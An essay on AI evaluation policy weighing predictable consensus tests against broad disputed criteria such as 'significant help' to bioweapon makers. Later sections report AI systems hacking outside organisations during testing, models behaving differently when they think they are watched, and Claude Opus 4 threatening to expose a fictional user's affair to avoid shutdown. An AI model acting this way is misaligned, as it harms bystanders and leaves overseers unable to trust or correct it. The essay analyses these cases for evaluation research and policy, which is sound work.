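# Narrow agreed tests and broad disputed criteria in AI evaluation

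## What is being traded, and the terms needed to discuss it

AI evaluation is the practice of testing AI models to learn what they can do, how they behave and whether they are safe to release. Developers test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent researchers test them too. The largest developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 among the laws that increasingly require such frameworks. Whoever designs the tests therefore has a say in what developers must do. A designer can use tests that nearly everyone accepts, whose results are easy to predict but which cover only what people have agreed on. Broader requirements cover more of what might go wrong, but people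 disagree about what they mean.

Suppose a company must decide whether its new model would give dangerous help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It could use a fixed set of a few hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, with an answer key, and require extra safeguards if the model scores above, say, 70 per cent. Or it could ask directly whether the model gives a novice "significant" help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, words its own threshold that way, covering models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons.

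With the question set, the company can test an unfinished model, see a score of 61, and know what a regulator running the same test would conclude. But the questions cover written knowledge, and making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. A model could score under the limit and still patiently teach someone the lab work. The "significant help" criterion covers that teaching, but two biologists can read the same conversations with the model and disagree about whether the help was significant, and the company cannot tell in advance which of them the regulator will agree with.

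Predictability here is how well a developer can foresee, before acting, what an assessor will conclude. A predictable test can still be bad. For example, a limit of 100 per cent would be perfectly predictable but would clear almost every model. Breadth is the share of relevant risks and situations on which a test or requirement gives guidance. An agreed test is an evaluation whose tasks, procedure and scoring most affected parties accept. A wider criterion is a broad requirement, such as "no significant help to a weapon-maker", whose meaning or application people still dispute.

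### Two meanings of "standard"

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "standard" for two nearly opposite things. Engineers use it for a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the international definition, which requires that the document be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Lawyers use the word for a command like "take reasonable care", where a judge or regulator decides what it requires after the event. They contrast it with a rule, such as a speed limit. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law is given its content before or after people act.

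The engineers' document is a consensus standard, the lawyers' command is an open-ended legal standard, and the speed limit is a bright-line rule. A detailed consensus standard is more like the speed limit than like "reasonable care", because a developer can read its requirements beforehand.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe a further confusion. Companies and officials often speak of AI evaluations as if they were consensus standards, which experts agree on after deliberation. In other technical fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. In AI, the evaluations came first, new ones keep appearing, and there is little agreement on which suits which purpose, so a company can choose one that it passes.

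Their essay rests on policy documents and company statements, so it cannot show how common the problem is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the scale. With 29 expert reviewers, the team examined 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, and reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, including definitions of "harmlessness".

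### What consensus means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two main international bodies for consensus standards. Their joint procedures define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also involve trying to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. They add in a note that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

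If a committee is drafting a consensus standard for the biology question set and one company objects to the 70 per cent limit, the committee's leaders first ask whether an important part of the interests concerned shares the objection and has kept it up. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail, because ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. The company can appeal, and national votes come later under separate rules.

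So "agreed" depends on someone's judgement about whose opposition counts. In a formal committee, the leaders make that judgement. Most AI evaluations never go before such a committee. For these, acceptance by "most of those affected" is a matter of degree, and people can dispute it.

### Precise is not the same as agreed

It is tempting to suppose that agreed requirements are the precise ones and disputed requirements the vague ones. Plenty of examples break the pattern.

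At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, governments accepted that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories. The phrase leaves open how much assistance is meaningful, which probably made wide agreement easier to reach.

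Cyber attacks offer a better example than biology of a precise requirement that lacks agreement. Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add safeguards if its model completes, even once, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Anyone with the simulation can check the result. But the proposal comes from four researchers and binds nobody, and they present the risk estimates around it as a rough first calibration based largely on their own assumptions.

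| | Agreed | Disputed, or not yet agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Marking a school mathematics answer right when it matches the answer key | Requiring safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step simulated attack within 100 million tokens |
| Vague | The principle that models able to "meaningfully assist" weapon-makers could pose severe risks | Deciding whether a particular model gives a novice "significant" help |

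The two entries in the bottom row use almost the same words, but people who agree on the principle start to disagree when they have to apply it to a particular model. Anthropic had difficulty applying its own wording, writing in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report published with that model) that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now describe that lower level of danger in similar terms, but decline to build on the similarity because shared vague wording is a weaker basis than a shared measurement.

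The table also shows how breadth trades off against foreseeable verdicts. Agreeing on a vague principle sacrifices little breadth, because the words still cover everything, but it gives a developer little help in foreseeing a verdict. A precise limit that only one assessor uses lets the developer foresee only that assessor's verdict. When a requirement is both precise and agreed, the developer can foresee the verdict of any assessor who has accepted it, but the most breadth is lost, because the requirement covers only what people can specify and will all accept. For help with biological weapons, almost no requirements are both precise and agreed. Anterola and colleagues set out to derive a common numerical limit and concluded that the evidence was too thin to defend one.

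### From a risk to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. It involves a series of choices, and people can agree on some while disputing others.

The chain starts with a risk model, an account of how a measured ability could lead to harm in the world. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities: the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. They then split the chance of success into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker must get through all six, so the overall chance is

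P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of passing that stage given success at all the earlier ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting through planning and a 1 per cent chance of getting through the other five stages together. A model that makes planning certain doubles the overall chance, from 0.5 to 1 per cent. A model that raised a later stage from 10 to 50 per cent would multiply the chance by five. Where a model helps therefore matters as much as how much it knows.

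Assessors can try to agree on who the attacker is, which stages count, and what the attacker could do without the model. The last of these is the baseline for measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Using today's tools, including rival AI models, would make the same model look less dangerous.

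For their tasks, many developers use question sets much like the imaginary one above. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, covers biological knowledge and the design of experiments, and acknowledges that other abilities could also matter in real use. The issue is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. One part of this, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls content validity, is whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. The biology tests do poorly on content validity. Anterola and colleagues find that they mostly cover planning and some of the enhancement stage, while formulation and delivery, which may matter most, have no agreed method of evaluation.

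A test can also measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks measured different abilities, each should agree more closely with others of its own kind, but on the whole they did not. One score on a well-known test of social bias tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. These correlations between rankings do not prove that the abilities are the same, because a model that is good at one thing is often good at others, but they are a reason for caution about reading a biology score as a measure of danger.

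Question sets can also reach saturation, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes them. If every new model scored 95 per cent, all of them would exceed the limit of 70, and the scores would not show which one helps a novice most. This may be partly why it is hard to set down an agreed set of questions in a document. In its 2024 plan, NIST listed methods and metrics for testing AI as ready for consensus standards, but put the datasets used in testing among the topics that needed more scientific work.

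An assessor who distrusts question sets can test people instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. Those with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those with Beam 0.4. Beam's developers pointed to the small sample and one extreme result, and concluded only that neither model gave novices material uplift. Even that conclusion seems too strong, because such a small and noisy trial can easily miss real help. The developers themselves treat the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It comes closer than an exam to the question that matters, but its answer is much less certain.

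Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that assessors use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task on a small token budget may succeed on a larger one, which is why the proposed cyber limit specifies 100 million tokens. Without an agreed level of elicitation effort, two assessors can run the same tasks on the same model and honestly report different abilities.

Multiple-choice answers are fairly easy to score, but in tests of the Code World Model, the model sometimes gave answers in the wrong format, and the evaluators used a second model to extract them before marking. To score the virus plans in the Beam trial, experts had to weight each element by how much it mattered to the plan's success, and other experts might have chosen different weights. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16 per cent of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical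 tests to compare results.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It can be a number, like the 70 per cent, or a phrase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework because its thresholds are not quantitative, and recommends numerical limits on benchmarks or uplift studies. By contrast, Anthropic's policy of April 2026 no longer names in advance the evaluations that would show a threshold has been passed. It calls instead for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe.

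The chain ends in a decision about what the developer must now do, which can be easier to agree on than one might expect. In a 2024 primer on commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that people can accept such a commitment while disagreeing about whether the danger is near. In its example, if a model could guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that determined users could not get that advice out of it and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model. People still have to settle who decides when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that its GPT-5 model met the company's threshold for biological weapons, but applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution.

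### Three positions

People who accept all these terms still disagree about how much to rely on agreed tests and how much on wider criteria. Some would base the verdict on broadly agreed tests and widen its scope only as agreement grows. Others would judge models by wider criteria now and accept that assessors will sometimes reach different conclusions. A third group would require every developer to pass the agreed tests as a minimum, and add a wider duty to deal with dangers the tests miss.

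## The case for relying on tests that have broad agreement

People who would base verdicts on agreed tests tend to argue first that such tests help developers. A developer that can foresee the verdict can fix a problem during development, while that is still cheap. If its only duty is to avoid "significant" help, it may not learn that it guessed wrong until a regulator penalises it. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) object to loosely worded regulation for this reason. They expect small firms to suffer most, because such firms often cannot hire specialists to work out good practice, as large developers can.

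Advance notice also helps a developer who wants to pass without making its model any safer. A company that has seen the biology questions could train its model to get those wrong and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. But a regulator could publish the subject, the scoring and the limit while keeping the questions secret. The result would be a little less predictable for the company, since it could only estimate its score from similar questions.

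Agreement also lets people compare results. If one developer reports 61 on its own question set and another reports 74 on a different one, the scores don't show which model is more dangerous. *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, calls consensus standards important for evaluations that others can repeat and compare, but adds that common methods still need more research. Governments have since started to write such methods down. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government institutes, covers automated tests of language models. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), these tests use repeatable methods, score each item without direct human judgement, and can help organisations compare models at scale.

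Scores on the same questions are not always comparable. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the prompt format, the settings used to generate answers and the surrounding software are all part of what a test measures. Defenders of agreed tests can reply that people should agree on the settings too, as in the proposed cyber limit, which specifies 100 million tokens. That makes scores comparable but narrows what they mean, because a score with one set of tools is a poor guide to what the model will do next month with better ones.

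Agreed tests also make it harder for an assessor to hide bias. Suppose a regulator has to judge models from a foreign developer and a domestic one whose chief executive is a friend of the minister. Under the "significant help" criterion, it could clear the domestic model and fail the foreign one on much the same evidence, and give respectable reasons for both decisions. If an agreed test has a maximum permitted score of 70, and the domestic model scores 74 and the foreign one 61, the regulator would have to disregard the results in public to reach the same decisions. An honest regulator also benefits, because it can point to the score if the minister presses it to clear the domestic model.

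*Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) questions this neutrality. It uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that people with political and economic incentives construct AI standards, and that these standards are neither objective nor neutral. On this view, agreement only moves discretion from the assessor to the test's writer, who had to choose 70 rather than 60. Governments are fairly open about their interest in such choices. For example, NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network's discussions of evaluation methods.

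Defenders of agreed tests can accept all of this and still prefer to argue about the limit while the rules are being drafted. The drafters choose one limit for every developer, and opponents can contest it before anyone has seen the next model's score. That seems a real improvement on granting favours case by case, though a smaller one if the leading developers sit on the drafting committee and already know roughly how their models would score.

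### Sharing costs and accepting results

Using the same tests across countries could save money even if the countries' laws differ. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) makes this argument on OECD.AI, a policy site run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, though the views are the author's own. If one country requires an evaluation and another makes the same evaluation voluntary, a company can run it once and show the result to both. This ability of regulators with different rules to use the same evidence is called interoperability. A company that had to satisfy ten countries for each of its five models would run five evaluations instead of fifty. Tiedrich expects the savings to make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but does not estimate how large the savings would be.

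Countries that rely on a shared test also share its blind spots. If ten countries each ran an independent test with a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 0.1 per cent (0.5^10). A single shared test would still miss it half the time. But real tests are much less independent. Anterola and colleagues found that the existing biology tests mostly cover planning and neglect the same later stages, so running all of them would add less protection than the arithmetic suggests. Tiedrich recommends balancing standardisation with customisation to allow for different languages, cultures, uses and norms. That would let a country add its own tests to a common core, but each addition would reduce the saving from sharing tests, and the roadmap does not specify how many to add.

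Defenders of agreed tests also hope that rivals will accept the findings. A developer can easily dismiss a competitor's test, and a government can dismiss a hostile state's, but rejecting the result of a procedure they helped write is more awkward. There is a little evidence that rivals can at least discuss procedures. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described nearly two years of unofficial talks on testing military AI between academics and former officials from the United States, China and a third, international delegation. The talks led to a document on model practices.

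Countries can agree on how to test a weapon more easily than they can accept a rival's finding that their own weapon fails, and the participants did not speak for their governments. UK AISI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, also lists ten members of the evaluation network, and China is not one of them. A country that agreed to a test and then rejected an unwelcome result would have to explain why it changed its mind, and it might lose some credibility. This argument for agreed tests has less evidence behind it than the others.

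### Voluntary consensus standards as a second-best

Beyond particular tests, Mueller and Yoo propose that voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies develop through open processes, should do much of what people now expect AI regulation to do. They call this a "second-best" solution.

An ideal system would be accountable to the public, well informed, specific enough to guide developers, quick to change and cheap to enforce. Mueller and Yoo think no system can be all of these at once. Public accountability takes time, detailed specifications go out of date, and the people who know most about AI often have interests that differ from the public's. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's idea of the "nirvana" fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. Consensus standards therefore only need to be better than the available alternatives.

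They also assume that somebody will write detailed specifications for AI in any case, whether a legislature, a regulator or courts ruling on liability, so the question is who should. They argue that private bodies can draw on people whom governments struggle to hire (they cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs), revise their documents faster and work across borders. Their example of slow regulation is the compute threshold, which triggers legal duties when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. California's SB 1047 would have set one at 10²⁶ operations. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation, and commentators said the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

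A private committee could easily have chosen the same bad measure. Its advantage would have been correcting the measure sooner, but that is not guaranteed. European standards bodies, for example, have been late with the documents meant to support the EU AI Act.

Most of Mueller and Yoo's evidence comes from earlier digital technologies. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but users chose Wi-Fi, which had better range and speed. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers, frustrated with the slow Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which then standardised the web. A few years earlier, ISO had planned an elaborate set of network protocols called OSI, with the backing of many governments. It lost to the IETF's protocols, which engineers approved only after seeing working versions.

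These cases support competition between private bodies, but they apply only partly to safety tests. A manufacturer has a strong reason to follow the Wi-Fi standard because its devices cannot connect otherwise, whereas a developer that ignores a biology test loses nothing immediately and may save money. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI systems depend much less than the internet on everyone following the same specifications, and that some consensus standards, such as those on bias, may bring a company no quick benefit. The OSI case also complicates their argument, because ISO, which lost that contest by standardising too early, now writes consensus standards for AI. Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and IEC for giving independent experts and civil society no formal way to take part directly, and for charging 199 Swiss francs for their main document on managing AI.

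Mueller and Yoo argue that a company would adopt a voluntary test its model might fail because it would fear public criticism and tougher regulation, and because it already faces negligence lawsuits, in which following a consensus standard can count as evidence of reasonable care. This is sensible, but reasonable care is an open-ended legal standard, so the voluntary scheme relies partly on the kind of broad duty it was supposed to make less necessary.

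### The charge of industry capture

The most serious objection to private standards bodies is that the industry will run them, and Mueller and Yoo accept much of it. Companies understand the technology better than the other participants and can employ full-time standards staff. A large firm can press for requirements that raise its smaller rivals' costs. Antitrust law partly limits this, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats that law as the central legal constraint on self-regulation in the United States.

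Part of their defence is that governments have the same problem. They cite a study that found industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups had. They also argue that the AI industry is too divided to take a single position, since chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and application makers want different things.

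For the rest, Mueller and Yoo rely on better procedures. If civil society groups made up 15 per cent of a committee and most of them objected to a proposal, the committee could still declare consensus under the ISO/IEC definition. A rule requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent this. Mueller and Yoo would also pay for under-represented groups to attend. They cite ICANN, the private body that manages internet names and numbers, as proof that such institutions can survive conflicts of interest, though they admit that people still complain about the influence of the companies that sell domain names.

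The comparison with government shows that capture happens in both government and private bodies, but not where it is worse. Mueller and Yoo concede that it may be more pronounced in private bodies, because companies there help decide the outcome. Their point about divided interests is also weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations than for AI in general. Chipmakers and model developers may disagree on many things, but none of them gains much from a low limit that delays new models. Requiring consensus within each group looks like the best of the proposed remedies, but it would give each group the veto that ISO/IEC's rules deny to objectors.

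### Asking scientists which evaluations to trust

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Somebody has to say which tools those are. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, nominates NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Other bodies gather evidence about AI, most notably the International AI Safety Report, but he knew of none whose job was to bring scientists to agreement. (He wrote before the United Nations formed its own scientific panel on AI.)

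Under this proposal, researchers would try to agree on which evaluations reliably measure what they are meant to measure and how much each costs to run. Politicians would still decide how much testing to demand. Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through debate instead of voting. When they can't agree, they can present rival interpretations and use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views.

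Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people who differ on the big questions can still agree on better measurement or on how to reduce their uncertainty. No biosecurity evaluation currently has consensus support, and he argues that if a formal process established this, researchers would know what to build and policymakers would know what they lack. This may be the proposal's most attractive feature, because it would show how narrow the agreed tests are. But knowing that there is no agreed biosecurity test does not help a company decide whether to release its model, and a careless regulator could wrongly conclude from the lack of a test that there is no danger.

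Bommasani himself raises a harder problem. Critics of the IPCC say its authors focus on outcomes they can agree to quantify, and so play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Recording dissent helps, but a regulator who wants a list of approved evaluations will probably use it and skip the dissents.

### What agreed tests leave uncovered

People who favour relying on agreed tests do not claim that these tests cover everything. Yoo (2026) writes in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that all testing of real-world behaviour is incomplete, because testers can try only a finite number of situations and the world keeps producing new ones. His example is a consensus standard for automated driving from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six that only real-world validation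 can demonstrate. Some gaps are more basic. UK AISI reports a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning the model together with its tools and surroundings, but no settled way to do it.

They reply that a wide duty does not cover these gaps either if nobody can enforce it. Mueller and Yoo make a similar complaint about the ethical principles for AI that companies and governments have published over the past decade, which give little guidance on how to build or use a system. Critics go further and accuse companies of adopting them for show. Yoo adds that an assessor needs something to measure against. If the biology test misses hands-on help in the laboratory, adding "and the model must not give significant help of any other kind" makes the requirement broader on paper, but a regulator who cannot tell significant help from trivial help will catch no more dangerous models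 than before.

Whether wide duties are unenforceable depends on who enforces them and when. Courts regularly apply "reasonable care" to new situations, and Mueller and Yoo count on them to do so when an AI system injures someone. By then, the court can hear evidence about what caused the injury. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help build a biological weapon has no injury to examine and cannot safely wait for one. The argument against wide duties is therefore strongest for the catastrophic risks that agreed tests cover worst.

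## The case for wider criteria that are still disputed

Supporters of wider criteria conclude from the same gap that regulators can't wait for agreement. People have to notice a danger, work out how to measure it and argue about the results before they can agree on a test, so agreed tests tend to cover the dangers people have known about longest. A regulator who relied on those tests would be slowest to act on the newest dangers, which in AI may be among the worst.

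Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) write in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation methods are poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Taylor (2026) recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. A test of hacking skill measures whether a model can break into a computer, not whether it will break into a bystander's. A criterion such as "the model must not attack systems it has no permission to touch" would have covered these incidents even if nobody had yet designed a test for them.

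Taylor, who runs an AI company, takes the incidents as a reason for more public and standardised tests. He contrasts the incidents with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. But biologists don't agree on what makes help "significant" in the way that mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid.

### How a fixed test changes what developers do

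In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed work on the measure and neglect what it stands for. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, apply this to AI. They accept that stricter protocols and better benchmarks help, but think the problem will always return. A secret question set stops a company from training on the exact questions, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, possibly without anyone having intended this. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

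An ordinary test leaves a model unchanged, so Gasser and colleagues overstate one point when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. The result affects the model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, which is a more ordinary problem.

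A wider criterion is harder for a company to game. If the company must avoid giving significant help by any route, lowering its model's biology score to 69 is not enough to show compliance, because the regulator can also look at trials with novices or reports of misuse. But if a model behaves well whenever it is watched, a biologist who reads its test conversations will be misled as easily as someone who scores its answers against a key. The advantage of the wider criterion must therefore come mostly from evidence about real use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law already authorizes this kind of continuing evaluation, but Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped and lacked even common terminology. Evidence from real use also arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model.

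Gasser and colleagues would keep measurement rather than replace it with a vague duty. They want several measures used as checks on one another, because a single score can rise while some aspect of safety gets worse. They would also give every major evaluation an expiry date, after which regulators could rely on it only if someone had shown that it still measured what it was meant to. For the biology questions, this would mean checking every year or so whether models with low scores give novices little help. Developers would still have definite tests to prepare for, but they would know that the tests might not last.

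### What agreement leaves out

Suppose a committee is choosing between three ways to test whether an AI model can help people make biological weapons: a question set, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, and a panel of biologists who judge whether the model's help is significant. Some members object to the cost of the trial and others to the discretion of the panel. The committee chooses the question set because it is cheap and has an answer key, although perhaps no member thinks it is the best measure of danger.

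Cost could have the same effect on cyber tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a company that evaluates AI said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. The company said that to build it responsibly, it would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A committee would agree much more easily on a test that used published flaws.

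A test that is easy to agree on can still be informative about what it measures. The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably do about as well on similar questions, but real attackers do not choose their tasks from a question set and may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. The paper therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and concludes that safeguards must go beyond the abilities the model demonstrated. Someone still has to judge how far beyond, because even an agreed test cannot settle that.

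The omissions matter more if people read them as permission. Suppose the committee leaves out hands-on laboratory help because its members cannot agree on how to measure it. A year later, a company discovers that its model can patiently guide users through laboratory work. Its lawyers can argue that this behaviour is acceptable because the experts considered it and decided not to include it, and a regulator who objects will seem to be changing the rules.

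The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a partial parallel. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues say the company adapted to the measurement and not to the purpose behind it. But Volkswagen was cheating, and US law separately banned such software, whereas a developer that used a gap in the biology test would break no rule. The ban supports the case for wider criteria in one respect, because it gave regulators grounds to act against cars that had passed the official test.

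A committee could state at the top of its document that passing the test is not enough. A company could then no longer claim that passing gave it permission, but it would also lose much of the predictability that made the test attractive.

### How evaluations acquire the authority of consensus standards

All of this assumes that the tests are agreed, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that many evaluations only appear to be. They start from three features of a consensus standard: it is technical, it rests on consensus, and that consensus depends on people who know the field. Most consensus standards are voluntary, so organisations adopt them only if they trust the process. Standards bodies try to earn that trust by encouraging affected groups to take part and seeking terms they can all accept.

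AI evaluations mostly bypass this process. A company or research group writes one, often in isolation and with little concern about conflicts of interest, and releases it. When companies and officials then talk about the evaluation as if it were a consensus standard, people assume that it is neutral, that it credibly measures something like safety or fairness, and that it works equally well for everyone, though nobody has established any of this.

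The people who write an evaluation then gain authority over its subject. Abdu and Jacobs use the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as leading the way in safety and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections. They argue that creating evaluations comes to serve as proof of expertise in all these subjects. As a result, AI experts gain influence over questions that specialists in consumer protection, privacy or civil rights used to handle.

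Finally, evaluations look technical, which hides the policy decisions in them. Someone has to decide whose safety matters, which capabilities are important, and which languages and cultural norms a test should respect. If the biology questions are all in English, for example, whoever wrote them has in effect decided not to test the help a model gives in other languages. This choice looks like a detail of the dataset, though a government that made it openly would have to defend it.

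Abdu and Jacobs add that comparisons with older industries can help companies delay regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars, and that measurement needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. Their reading is debatable, because the purpose of the funding in the passage they quote is to make a testing and auditing regime effective.

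Their essay supports wider criteria only in part. They object to false consensus, but they don't simply ask for more criteria. They see the lack of agreement as a weakness because it lets companies choose evaluations strategically, and a longer list of disputed criteria would give companies more to choose from. They also argue that making evaluations more like consensus standards wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluations would gain even more authority while the political choices stayed hidden. They want specialists in each kind of harm and the people affected to deliberate before evaluations are written. In the biology case, that means settling in public how much help to a weapon-maker is too much before anyone writes the questions. This order is sensible, but it requires the slow process that supporters of wider criteria don't want to wait for.

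### What evaluators say about their own work

NPR interviewed evaluators after OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a document promising, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make a test's results informative outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

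Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, thinks evaluations are some of the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he said it is hard to know at any given moment whether they are enough.

Evaluators' working conditions make the scientific problem worse. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four days. A voluntary code that several evaluation organisations have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

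These admissions are a problem for both sides. If specialists cannot say which tests are sufficient, a regulator would be rash to treat any one test's result as decisive. But an assessor who applied the "significant help" criterion would depend on the same specialists to answer a harder question in the same four days.

Some companies have responded by offering more access. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. (Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.) Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects to treating such access as evidence. An evaluator inside the company could read internal messages and watch training runs and still not know whether the finished model would help a novice grow a pathogen.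 Finding out requires a study designed to answer that question and enough time to carry it out.

### Selective enforcement and guesswork

A disputed criterion makes it easier to treat similar models differently. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, reports that Anthropic disputes that the technique at issue is dangerous, says rival models can do the same, and complains that the government has shown almost none of its evidence. The government may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether it held Anthropic's rivals to the same criterion.

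Officials can also be selective in a developer's favour. Scheming evaluations test whether a model will secretly act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. In one, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such evaluations for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said this showed that the evaluations used flawed methods designed to grab headlines. The criticism of the methods was reasonable, because the researchers had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. But when every measure of a danger is open to dispute, officials can dismiss findings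 they dislike and accept equally weak ones that suit them.

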